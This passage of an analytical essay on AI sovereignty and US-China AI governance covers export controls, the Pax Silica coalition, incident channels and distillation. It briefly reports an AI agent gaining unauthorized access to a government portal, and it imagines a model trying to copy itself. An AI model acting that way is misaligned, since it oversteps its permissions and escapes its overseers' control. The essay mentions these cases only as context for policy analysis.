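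India, by contrast, has a foothold in data, computing and norms but much less control over the models themselves, Singh and Sengupta find. Skills can create a further dependence. Nvidia has trained more than 100,000 AI developers in India, and some Indian start-ups build their services on its Hindi model. The Gulf states have more money to spend on data centers and Arabic models, but most of the advanced chips in those data centers would still be American designs.

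Singh and Sengupta also offer a formal model of how far a government should open its AI sector to foreign partners. Openness, O, runs from 0 (complete self-sufficiency) to 1 (full participation in international networks). Its benefits are g ln(1 + kO), which grow more slowly as openness increases, and its risks are pO, which grow steadily. The government gives weight α to sovereignty and 1 − α to openness, and λ measures how much it worries about the risks. It therefore chooses O to maximize

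(1 − α) g ln(1 + kO) − λpO

The best choice is the point where a little more openness adds as much benefit as risk, or (1 − α)gk/(1 + kO) = λp. Solving for O gives

O* = (1 − α)g/(λp) − 1/k

as long as the result lies between 0 and 1. Suppose that α = 0.5, g = 1, k = 4 and λp = 0.5. The government then chooses an openness of 0.75. If a scare raises λp to 0.8, it cuts openness to 0.375 but doesn't cut itself off. (These numbers are invented.)

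The model explains why a government might pay for its own AI and keep buying abroad, but it leaves out two risks that matter in a dispute. A supplier can withdraw everything at once, while in the formula risk rises smoothly with openness. A country may also be unable to replace its imported chips, yet buying them raises its score because the model counts spending on computing power as sovereignty.

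Yew and colleagues find a similar gap in the history of oil. In the 1970s new contracts gave oil-producing countries more formal ownership, but governments that couldn't see into the companies' operations often had little real authority over them. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because the oil was already under the host country's soil, while AI companies bring the chips and models with them. If anything, this leaves a country buying AI in a weaker position than an oil-producing country, since it has less to withhold.

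### Access and the suspension of June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both were versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was public and had safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had some safeguards removed and went to far fewer users. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone rather than try to sort its users by nationality, but kept its older models available.

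The US government cited national security. Anthropic understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping people find weaknesses in software. According to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*, the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem and disagreed that this justified recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

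The controls lasted 18 days. According to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), the Commerce Department first let Anthropic resume some use of Mythos 5, then lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. The government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

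The European Union had obtained access to Mythos only in early June, after weeks of negotiation, according to Al Jazeera's *أنثروبيك تهز أوروبا*. A European Commission spokesperson now said that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners, and that the episode further illustrated why Europe needed more technological sovereignty. Benjamin Haddad, France's minister for European affairs, said that Europe must not remain an open market for technology that others design, finance and control. Geert Wilders, the Dutch far-right leader, wrote that he wanted Fable 5 back and that the Netherlands should develop its own models faster. Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic* reports both reactions.

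The Commission is asking for two different things. With greater technological sovereignty, Europe would no longer need American permission. A rule against discrimination would leave Europe dependent but limit what Washington could do with its power, so the United States would lose some control over its own exports. Here the European claim to access conflicts directly with the American claim to freedom from outside rules.

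European researchers disagreed along the same lines in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin argued that Europe must build and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubted that Europe could compete, and proposed securing access through contracts tied to investment in data centers and backed by credible trade threats. Building models would take years and a great deal of electricity, and Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen said Europe is short of large data centers and generating capacity.

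Röttger's plan has to overcome the kind of commitment problem Fearon described. The United States could sincerely promise access to today's models, then break the promise when a more dangerous one appears. The trade threats and investments are meant to ensure that breaking it would hurt the United States. Cutting off foreign access already hurts the country somewhat, because in June the order also shut out American users. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, cited by Al Jazeera, thought Washington would struggle to sustain such a policy because so many foreigners work at American AI companies.

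### Why join a coalition that another state leads?

In December 2025, six months before the suspension, the United States and six other countries signed a declaration founding Pax Silica, a group meant to secure the AI supply chain. AsiaOne's *Singapore joins US-led multilateral 'Pax Silica' partnership on artificial intelligence* lists the other six as Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom, and describes the declaration as non-binding. India joined in February 2026.

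On June 25, while the suspension was still in force, Jacob Helberg, the US official who leads the initiative, hosted a summit in Washington. He announced there that the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece had joined (Jewish Insider, *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration*, 2026). The suspension evidently didn't stop them from joining, but it may not have prompted them to join either, since governments usually prepare such steps well in advance. When The National raised the restrictions on Anthropic, a State Department representative replied that American dominance in technology was compatible with protecting critical technologies (*US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026).

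On November 15, four days before Trump's speech in Shenzhen, ten Pax Silica members signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the United Kingdom. According to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026), Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign a week later.

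The text, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces in full, opens with the signatories' shared interest in the "sovereignty, security, and prosperity" of their peoples. The signatories call economic security fundamental to national security and define what members should protect. "Sensitive technologies" are goods, software, materials and knowledge that are essential to AI supply chains and that would give hostile actors a military or intelligence advantage or undue economic leverage, or could cause serious harm if misused. "Critical infrastructure" includes ports, communications, energy systems and digital platforms. The signatories resolve to set up working groups, and the State Department proposed five, on topics from AI adoption to supply chain security. According to a footnote, "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term, refers to artificial intelligence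 for some participants.

One reason a government that wants AI sovereignty might sign such a text is that it worries more about dependence on China than on the United States. The original *Pax Silica Declaration* calls for reducing "excessive dependencies" and criticizes overcapacity and dumping, which are standard Western complaints about Chinese industry. When India joined, Helberg spoke of saying no to "weaponised dependency" (Lokmat Times, *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*). A country that replaces Chinese minerals with Australian ones reduces its dependence on China even if it relies more on American chips.

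Access is another likely motive. Members say in the founding declaration, which lists frontier models among the areas for partnership, that they will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. A promise to endeavor would not have prevented the June suspension. The San Francisco text adds no stronger promise, and its definition of sensitive technologies could arguably support another suspension, since it covers software that would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

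Members may also expect some influence over the United States. Bean argues in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that Washington can't secure the supply chain alone and needs partners for minerals, manufacturing, logistics and investment. Dutch firms supply chipmaking machines and South Korean firms supply memory, both of which would be hard to replace. Israel's government has gone further and presented membership as a form of sovereignty. Erez Askal, who heads its National AI Directorate, said that true technological sovereignty comes through "Collaborative Sovereignty" and deep alliances (Israel National News, *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*). This claim would be more convincing if partners had a say in decisions like the one in June.

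Signing also commits a member to very little. The San Francisco Declaration refers to cooperation in enforcing "our respective policies", so each member keeps its own, and it includes no penalties or procedure for settling disputes. Before it was signed, Bean noted that critics found the group non-binding, unfocused and centered on the United States, and he had seen few tangible results. He also thought that the United States wanted to prevent a "digital sovereignty trap" in which countries go their own way or choose less secure technology. If he is right, the United States, which leads the coalition, hopes to make sovereign AI programs less separate, while some members hope to use the coalition to strengthen theirs. The declaration is worded loosely enough that countries with either aim can sign it.

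### Do sovereignty claims block agreement?

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal's *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000) compares international agreements by how binding they are, how precise they are, and how much power they delegate to an outside body such as a court. Hard law, which scores high on all three, makes promises more credible but also imposes what the paper calls "sovereignty costs". The mildest is having to accept an unwelcome result in a particular case. Losing authority over a whole area of policy is more serious, and the most serious is outside interference between a state and its own citizens or territory. Delegation is especially risky because the outside body may make decisions that nobody foresaw.

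Governments can lower these sovereignty costs by making an agreement non-binding, leaving its terms vague, or keeping the power to interpret it for themselves. Suppose a treaty would put foreign inspectors in data centers, and a government values the accidents avoided at 10 and the authority it would lose at 12. It would refuse. It might value the benefits of an arrangement to share warnings at only 4 but the lost authority at 1, and it would sign. On this account, high sovereignty costs lead to weaker agreements more often than to none.

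American actions in 2026 fit this fairly well. The US government had signed the San Francisco Declaration in the same week that it rejected "globalist regulation", and in September it had agreed with China to set up a channel for urgent communication about AI incidents. Neither step gave an outside body any authority over American AI.

It is harder to tell whether states really object on grounds of sovereignty or use the word as a respectable name for commercial interest. One test is whether a government accepts limits that it sets itself. If the Trump administration objected only to lost growth, it would probably avoid harsh restrictions at home too. But in June it imposed one that took an American company's best models off the market for 18 days, which suggests that it cares a good deal about who makes the rules. Still, a government could accept a short emergency measure and oppose permanent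 rules for purely economic reasons, so one episode can't settle the question.

A 1923 ruling also counters the argument that sovereignty stands in the way of agreement. In 1921 Germany had refused to let the *Wimbledon*, a ship carrying munitions for Poland, through the Kiel Canal, although the Treaty of Versailles had opened the canal to ships of all nations at peace with Germany. The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled against Germany, holding that a state does not abandon its sovereignty by accepting a treaty obligation, because the right to make such commitments is an attribute of sovereignty. In Krasner's terms, a government can use its international legal sovereignty, the standing to sign treaties, to give up some of its Westphalian sovereignty, as members of the European Union have done.

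States that guard their independence closely have made such trades. The United States, China and Russia all belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets international inspectors into commercial chemical plants. The day before Kratsios spoke at the Security Council, even Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would develop an AI system to help verify the ban on biological weapons.

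The reply shows that sovereignty is compatible with binding limits, but not when a government will agree to them. Germany had signed the Treaty of Versailles after losing a war, and Krasner distinguished commitments that leave a state better off from those that a stronger state imposes on it. A government that joins an American-led supply chain because it has nowhere else to buy chips is somewhere between the two. The San Francisco Declaration can't show how much its members would give up, because it requires almost nothing of them.

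## What can rivals agree on when AI is treated as a security matter?

Most of what the United States and China agreed about AI between 2024 and 2026 concerned security, even though disputes over security might be expected to be among the hardest to settle. Security claims let governments act quickly and harshly. The US government, for example, cited national security when it cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. A government that tried the same thing to protect an industry would probably have faced months of argument first.

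### How a subject becomes a security matter

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitization in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They argue that a subject becomes a security matter when someone with authority presents it as a threat to the survival of something people value, and an audience accepts that the threat justifies measures outside ordinary politics. The valued thing may be a state, a nation, an economy or the human species. If the audience isn't persuaded, the subject stays in ordinary politics. The theory applies whether or not the threat is real, since a government can securitize something harmless or ignore something deadly.

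If a president says that a rival's lead in AI would end the country's independence, and legislators and voters believe it, the government can block exports without the usual debate about lost sales. But the president will also find it harder to offer those exports in a later deal. In Fearon's bargaining model, survival language raises the value of what is at stake relative to the cost of conflict, which narrows the range of deals that both sides would accept. It may also make what is at stake politically impossible to divide. Buzan and his co-authors generally prefer to move issues back into ordinary politics, where people can bargain over them.

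But the theory is mainly about politics inside a state, and its implications for talks between states are less clear. A leader whom the public trusts with exceptional powers could use them to make a deal with a rival that the legislature would otherwise block. Buzan and Wæver also wrote in 2009 about threats to groups larger than a nation, such as the threat of nuclear war to humanity. If two rivals believe the same thing endangers them both, talk of survival gives them a reason to cooperate. The prediction of deadlock is therefore strongest when each side names the other as the threat.

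### Fears that rivals can share

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed in 1971 to tell each other immediately about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. Neither agreement reduced their arsenals, but both worked between enemies because a government that has launched a missile by mistake wants the other side to know it was a mistake.

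AI could cause similar accidents. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, gained unauthorized access to an Australian government portal, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Australia, an American ally, could ask for an explanation. If the portal had belonged to the Chinese government, officials in Beijing might have suspected an American attack. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter collection of Chinese specialists' views from May 2026, includes a warning from Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University that malfunctioning AI systems could be misread in this way.

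An invented example shows what a warning channel could add. Suppose that Chinese officials trace an intrusion to American servers and think there is a 60 percent chance that it was deliberate. They believe that Washington would report 90 percent of genuine accidents, and would also falsely report 30 percent of deliberate attacks as accidents. If a warning arrives, the chance that the attack was deliberate falls to

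(0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9) ≈ 0.33

If they think Washington would claim an accident as often after a deliberate attack as after a real accident, they learn nothing from the warning, and their estimate of the chance that the attack was deliberate stays at 60 percent. If the channel exists and no warning arrives, the estimate rises to about 91 percent, because an innocent government would probably have called. A channel therefore gives each side a reason to report promptly, but it also makes a government that stays silent look guilty. A government could make its warnings more believable by sharing technical logs, but these might expose how its systems work, a trade-off that arms inspectors also face.

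A channel is also useless if one side doesn't answer. In February 2023, after American jets shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said Beijing had declined its request for a call between the two countries' defense ministers.

Both governments also worry about criminals and terrorists. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown weaknesses in software. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Chinese officials at first treated the claim as American hype or a pretext for restricting access. They later worried that Chinese telecom networks and logistics systems would be exposed to such tools while China had no access to them. Lee thinks this gives Beijing a real incentive to support rules on misuse and crisis communication.

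Rivals who share a fear may still disagree on the remedy. Most Chinese developers release their models openly, so anyone can download and modify them. One way to keep powerful models from terrorists is to stop releasing them openly, but this would hurt Chinese companies far more than American ones. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) therefore recommends that Washington work with China to make open models safer rather than press it to abandon them.

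### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The US side wanted to discuss dangers such as AI that escapes human control, while the Chinese side turned to American export controls. China's foreign ministry said it had stated a "stern position" on US restrictions at the meeting. Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, later said Beijing had seen American proposals for limits as a trap.

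Mismatched delegations may also have hindered the talks. MacCarthy and Schonander describe an American team of technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, meeting a Chinese delegation of political and foreign policy officials. They think this mismatch is why the talks drifted into politics and trade. But if Beijing already saw AI safety as part of a larger contest with Washington, it had good reason to send officials who handle that contest.

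Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first substantive understanding on AI between the two countries. It required little of either government, because neither seems to have wanted a machine to make that decision. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that the two sides negotiated when and where to make the announcement, and that neither made its own restraint depend on the other's.

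The statement doesn't provide for inspections or define human control. An officer who has four minutes to approve a computer's recommendation is formally in control but might not feel able to reject it. AI could also influence the decision earlier, for example by judging whether a radar signal is a missile. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua University, considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and wants the two governments to agree on specific red lines. He would then bring in Britain, France and Russia.

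### The Beijing summit, May 2026

The two governments held no formal talks on AI risks for the next year and a half. They restarted the process when Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. Four days after the visit, a foreign ministry spokesman said the two presidents had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed to a formal dialogue (South China Morning Post, 2026).

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol on best practices to keep non-state actors from getting powerful models. China's ambassador in Washington had suggested a broader agenda, with the two countries competing to be safer. The Chinese announcement did not specify a scope.

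Beijing probably had other reasons to agree. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) suggests that the Chinese government was trying to forestall new US tariffs and export controls and to gain time. Promising to talk about AI was a small concession toward that end. But Paul Triolo, another contributor to DigiChina, thought the summit had failed at its central task of reaffirming an October 2025 pledge that neither side would take steps the other saw as major escalations, such as new controls on chips or rare earths.

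Bessent expected the AI talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but by late July the two sides had not set a date. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) said that they planned to meet before Xi's visit to Washington in September. According to Asia Times (2026), some Chinese commentators already thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead, and they expected it to tighten its controls anyway.

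### One forum with two names

China's Ministry of Commerce says the first session took place during economic talks in New York and Washington between September 20 and 23. Xi's state visit followed. When it ended, each government published its own version of what they had agreed, and ChinaTechNews quotes both.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
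| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warning channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The two texts probably describe the same forum and the same channel, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" as another name for AI in general. Researchers usually reserve the word for a hypothetical system that far exceeds humans in nearly every field. Under that definition, there would be no "SI incidents" to report yet.

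The White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to use the new term, as Arab News' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reports. The term doesn't appear in the Chinese text or in the state news agency's announcement, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Each president could use his preferred wording at home without causing the other a problem. Liu (2026) saw the same pattern at the Beijing summit, where both governments endorsed "strategic stability" but meant different things by it. Liu called this a "mutually useful ambiguity".

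More seriously, neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. An unexplained shutdown at a power plant could qualify, as could a company's discovery that its model had tried to copy itself. A government willing to report the shutdown might prefer to keep the company's discovery secret.

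Which part of each government runs the forum could also matter more than the forum's name. Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent lead both the trade talks and the AI dialogue, and China's Ministry of Commerce describes the dialogue as part of the economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. But China's foreign ministry presented it as a path toward global governance of AI with a central role for the United Nations (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). President Trump opposes global regulation of that kind.

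Putting trade negotiators in charge makes it easier to exchange concessions but harder to keep AI safety separate from export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend keeping them separate, and want technical experts to compare testing methods and safeguards without either side making concessions. Bessent's ideas for the dialogue include protocols for AI agents that nobody can control and for the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors. Those subjects would need specialists whom a finance ministry doesn't normally employ.

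The leaders had shown little interest in going further. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same. The two governments agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs.

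### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

On November 10, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings and protect both countries from AI risks. He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he described the warning channel as still being set up, so it was apparently not working six weeks after the leaders announced it. He added that neither country should have illusions about their differences over AI (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

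After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also reports the Chinese account, in which Xi called on the two countries to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. The Chinese account doesn't mention military decisions.

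Bessent's two statements don't quite match either, because one refers to all military decisions and the other to "major" actions. Only the first would clearly cover the automatic guns that warships use against incoming missiles, which sometimes have to fire faster than a person can react. Negotiators would normally settle such a question in writing, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the understanding. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

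The next day Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed to set up "joint guardrails" on AI. This was a change, because he had argued that regulation would help China win the AI race. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) points out that he didn't say what the guardrails would be, how they would apply or when the two sides would negotiate them. Trump was also under pressure at home, where a series of technology outages had led him to replace the White House cyber director.

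Measured against the four steps of success, the two countries had by then held talks and agreed on short texts, but they had not finished the channel they had promised. There is no sign that either had changed how it develops or uses AI. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the leaders were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, weeks before their trade truce expires on January 10, 2027.

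### Chips and remote access

The two governments have made much less progress on who may build the most capable AI. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Its rules rate chips by total processing performance, which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Since 2023, a score of 4,800 or more has generally triggered the license requirement. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, scores 4,992. Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers with a score of about 2,400, and its later H200 scores nearly 16,000.

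A higher score means that a chip can train a model faster, whatever the model is for, so the controls work by slowing down nearly everything a country does with AI.

Trump's administration later approved sales of the H200 to Chinese companies under license. By the time of the Beijing summit, the Chinese government was holding up the purchases. China's leading AI firms wanted the chips, Lee writes, but security officials were wary of anything more than a short-term reliance on American technology. This is close to what securitization theory would predict, since some officials in each government saw the sale as a threat to their own country, and the trade stalled even though companies on both sides wanted it.

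A Chinese company that can't import a chip because of export controls may still be able to rent one over the internet from a data center in a third country. On November 16, 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department limited this kind of remote use for some advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization told the newspaper that Washington should address the problems it had created.

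China still went ahead with the meeting, and Xi used it to call for more coordination on AI safety. At least for that week, the two leaders discussed shared dangers while their governments fought over chips. Bessent, who had just described the agreement on military decisions, also told CNBC that the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and could accept selling it none, though he saw the drawback that China would then make its own.

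### Copied models

American companies and officials also accuse Chinese developers of copying American models through distillation, which means putting a large number of questions to a strong model and training a weaker one to imitate the answers. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Most American developers forbid customers to use distillation to build a competing model.

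In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI has made a similar complaint against DeepSeek. Both accusers are competitors of the companies they accuse, and they hold most of the evidence. Even a company that can trace the accounts may struggle to show how much its model's answers improved a rival's model, which will also have benefited from books, websites and its developers' own research.

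The accusation combines a commercial complaint, that a rival gets the benefit of expensive research for the price of a subscription, with a security complaint, that a copied model may acquire the original's skills without its safeguards. By July 2026, according to Asia Times, intellectual property was expected to be near the top of the September summit's agenda, alongside the risks of frontier models. Yet the September texts mention only an exchange of views and the channel for incidents.

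Distillation also weakens the case for relying on chip controls alone. If a Chinese company can train a model on an American model's answers, it may need fewer chips to reach a given level of capability. American officials who want to preserve a lead then have reason to restrict access to models as well as chips, and each added restriction gives Beijing more evidence that preserving that lead is the real goal.

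### Why one side's safety measure is the other's containment

In the table below, each measure has a plausible safety purpose and would also hold back Chinese AI.

| Measure | Safety purpose | How it can look from Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on chips and remote access | Keep computing power out of weapons and cyber programs | A brake on all Chinese AI, including medicine and industry |
| Withholding the strongest cyber models | Keep attack tools from hostile users | Chinese networks stay open to weaknesses that others can find |
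| Limits on open models | Keep dangerous models from terrorists | An attack on how Chinese companies win users abroad |
| Action against distillation | Stop copies without safeguards | A barrier to catching up cheaply |
| A joint halt to training larger models | Reduce the risk of losing control | A permanent American lead |

A joint halt would leave the United States ahead even if American officials cared only about accidents. Suppose, for illustration, that American developers have 10 units of computing power and Chinese developers have 4. If both stop there, the United States keeps two and a half times as much computing power as China. If each may grow to 15, China can catch up completely, but the Americans reach the limit first and may see this limit as favoring China. Either agreement might reduce the danger of accidents, but the two governments could still disagree bitterly about which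 to choose.

China already uses this argument about nuclear weapons, refusing to negotiate reductions with the United States and Russia on the grounds that its arsenal is much smaller. The declaration that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued in Shenzhen promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no timetable and didn't mention a treaty (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)).

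Some American proposals also give Beijing reason for suspicion. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants export controls that keep the United States as far ahead of China as possible, as well as safety agreements that would place "some constraints" on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. He argues that the two goals are compatible and that safety talks should leave export controls aside. A Chinese negotiator might well notice that the same person wants both and describes only the American constraints as modest.

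Anthropic gave its Mythos model to about 150 organizations in 15 countries so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. No Chinese institution was among them, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned down a request from a Chinese think tank. The refusal is easy to justify, because someone who can find a weakness to repair it can also use it to break in. But it also left Chinese hospitals and banks without a defense that their foreign counterparts had. Triolo has suggested that Washington consider extending some protection to China for defensive purposes, although he elsewhere describes Chinese access to US models as "politically radioactive".

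Cai Cuihong of Fudan University describes the wider pattern as a paradox in which the harder each side seeks security through a technological lead, the less secure both may become. She favors cooperation on dangers in areas such as cyberattacks and nuclear command, provided China isn't "folded passively" into rules that the United States writes alone. She accepts the security label for the gravest risks, but in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, she warns against using AI security as a general excuse for "securitizing" civilian AI, open models, scientific exchange and the movement of researchers.

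The American and Chinese governments have also each treated warnings that AI endangers everyone as helping the other country. When prominent researchers and executives called for limits on frontier AI in September 2026, Trump dismissed fears of extinction as a "sick conspiracy" to help China. Chinese officials and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering meant to help the United States. Within weeks, the two governments nevertheless agreed on a communication channel for incidents, perhaps because it didn't require either to slow down.

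### Military AI beyond the two powers

In larger forums too, states sometimes accept a principle but decline to sign someone else's text. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call for responsible military AI at the first REAIM summit, in The Hague in 2023. The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a more detailed document that included human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The United States endorsed it and China did not. Xi accepted much the same nuclear principle in Lima two months later, so his government probably objected to the forum or to other parts of the text. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and the United States and China did not.

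In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command systems. The United States and Russia voted against it. The United States had already promised human control of nuclear decisions in a joint statement with Britain and France in 2022 and again with China in 2024, so it was evidently not voting to protect a right to let AI make those decisions. A nuclear power may be willing to declare its own policy but not want countries without nuclear weapons to set conditions for it.

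Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, are harder to agree on because armies expect to gain from them. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks on them, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea opposed. Russia argues that existing humanitarian law is enough and that the subject belongs in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the forum that already handles it. The convention's members gave a group of experts until their review conference in November 2026 to work out the elements of a possible agreement. The members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a binding rule that nearly all the others support.

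## How far do differences of ideology block agreement on AI?

American officials often describe AI as a contest between democracy and authoritarian rule. Opposed political systems do not rule out agreement, since the United States and China announced a warning channel in September 2026. Democracies also disagree with each other about AI. In February 2025 the United States refused to sign a declaration that China and most of America's democratic allies signed. People call disputes between rival political systems and disputes among democracies ideological, although the two concern different things.

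### Three disagreements with one name

The disagreement over political systems is about who should rule. In AI negotiations, it appears as a fear that authoritarian governments will use the technology to watch and control people, and a reluctance to let them have the strongest models.

Governments also disagree about how far to regulate companies. The European Union has a binding AI law, while the US federal government relies mostly on voluntary arrangements. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes an American executive order of June 2026 that lets developers give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

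Governments also disagree about human rights, especially about speech. Many European countries punish hate speech that the US Constitution protects, and American officials have called the EU's rules for online platforms censorship. China requires companies that offer generative AI to the public to uphold "core socialist values".

| Disagreement | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
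| Who should rule | Elected governments | Elected governments | The Communist Party |
| Rules for AI companies | Mostly voluntary at the federal level | A binding AI law | Binding rules and heavy state support |
| Speech | Very broad protection | Protection with more legal limits | Party control |

The United States and the EU both favor democratic government but disagree about how to regulate companies, an issue on which the EU is in some ways closer to China. Japan and the United Arab Emirates both regulate AI lightly, though Japan is a democracy and the UAE is authoritarian. The UAE and Qatar belong to Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain group, and Kazakhstan joined in June 2026, so the United States evidently doesn't require its AI partners to be democracies.

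Positions on regulation also shift. In the summer of 2026, the EU postponed its AI law's requirements for high-risk systems by 16 months, as Tanner and colleagues report, and the US government took two of Anthropic's models off the market for 18 days. Neither step fits the usual view that Europe regulates and the US leaves business alone.

### The summits at Bletchley and Seoul

At five meetings between 2023 and 2026, many of the same governments had to decide whether to sign rather different texts.

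| Meeting | Wording at issue | Who signed | Who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Possible "catastrophic" harm from the most capable models | 28 countries and the EU, including the US, the UK and China | No government that attended |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Democratic values in the leaders' text; safety, innovation and inclusion in the ministers' text | Ten countries and the EU (leaders); 27 countries and the EU (ministers) | China, which attended only the ministers' session |
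| Paris, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI, market concentration, international governance | About 60 countries and organizations, including China and the EU | The US and the UK |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Voluntary measures, wider access, national sovereignty | 87 countries and two organizations, including the US, the UK, China and Russia | No leading AI power |
| G7 at Évian, June 2026 | Cybersecurity, financial risks, protection of children | All seven members | No member; China does not belong |

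At Bletchley, governments balanced AI's "enormous global opportunities" against a risk of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", in passages Natorski quotes. They named cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as areas of particular concern. They also recognized a need to address human rights and regulation but left each country to decide how. China could accept this wording because it didn't commit the country to any particular view of rights.

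In Seoul six months later, the leaders of ten countries and the EU called for cooperation to protect "democratic values, the rule of law and human rights". China wasn't at that session, so its missing signature is weak evidence that it objected. It attended the ministers' meeting the next day but declined to sign their statement, apparently without explaining why. Saudi Arabia and the UAE both signed, so it's unlikely that the statement was unacceptable to authoritarian governments in general.

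### Why the United States and Britain declined in Paris

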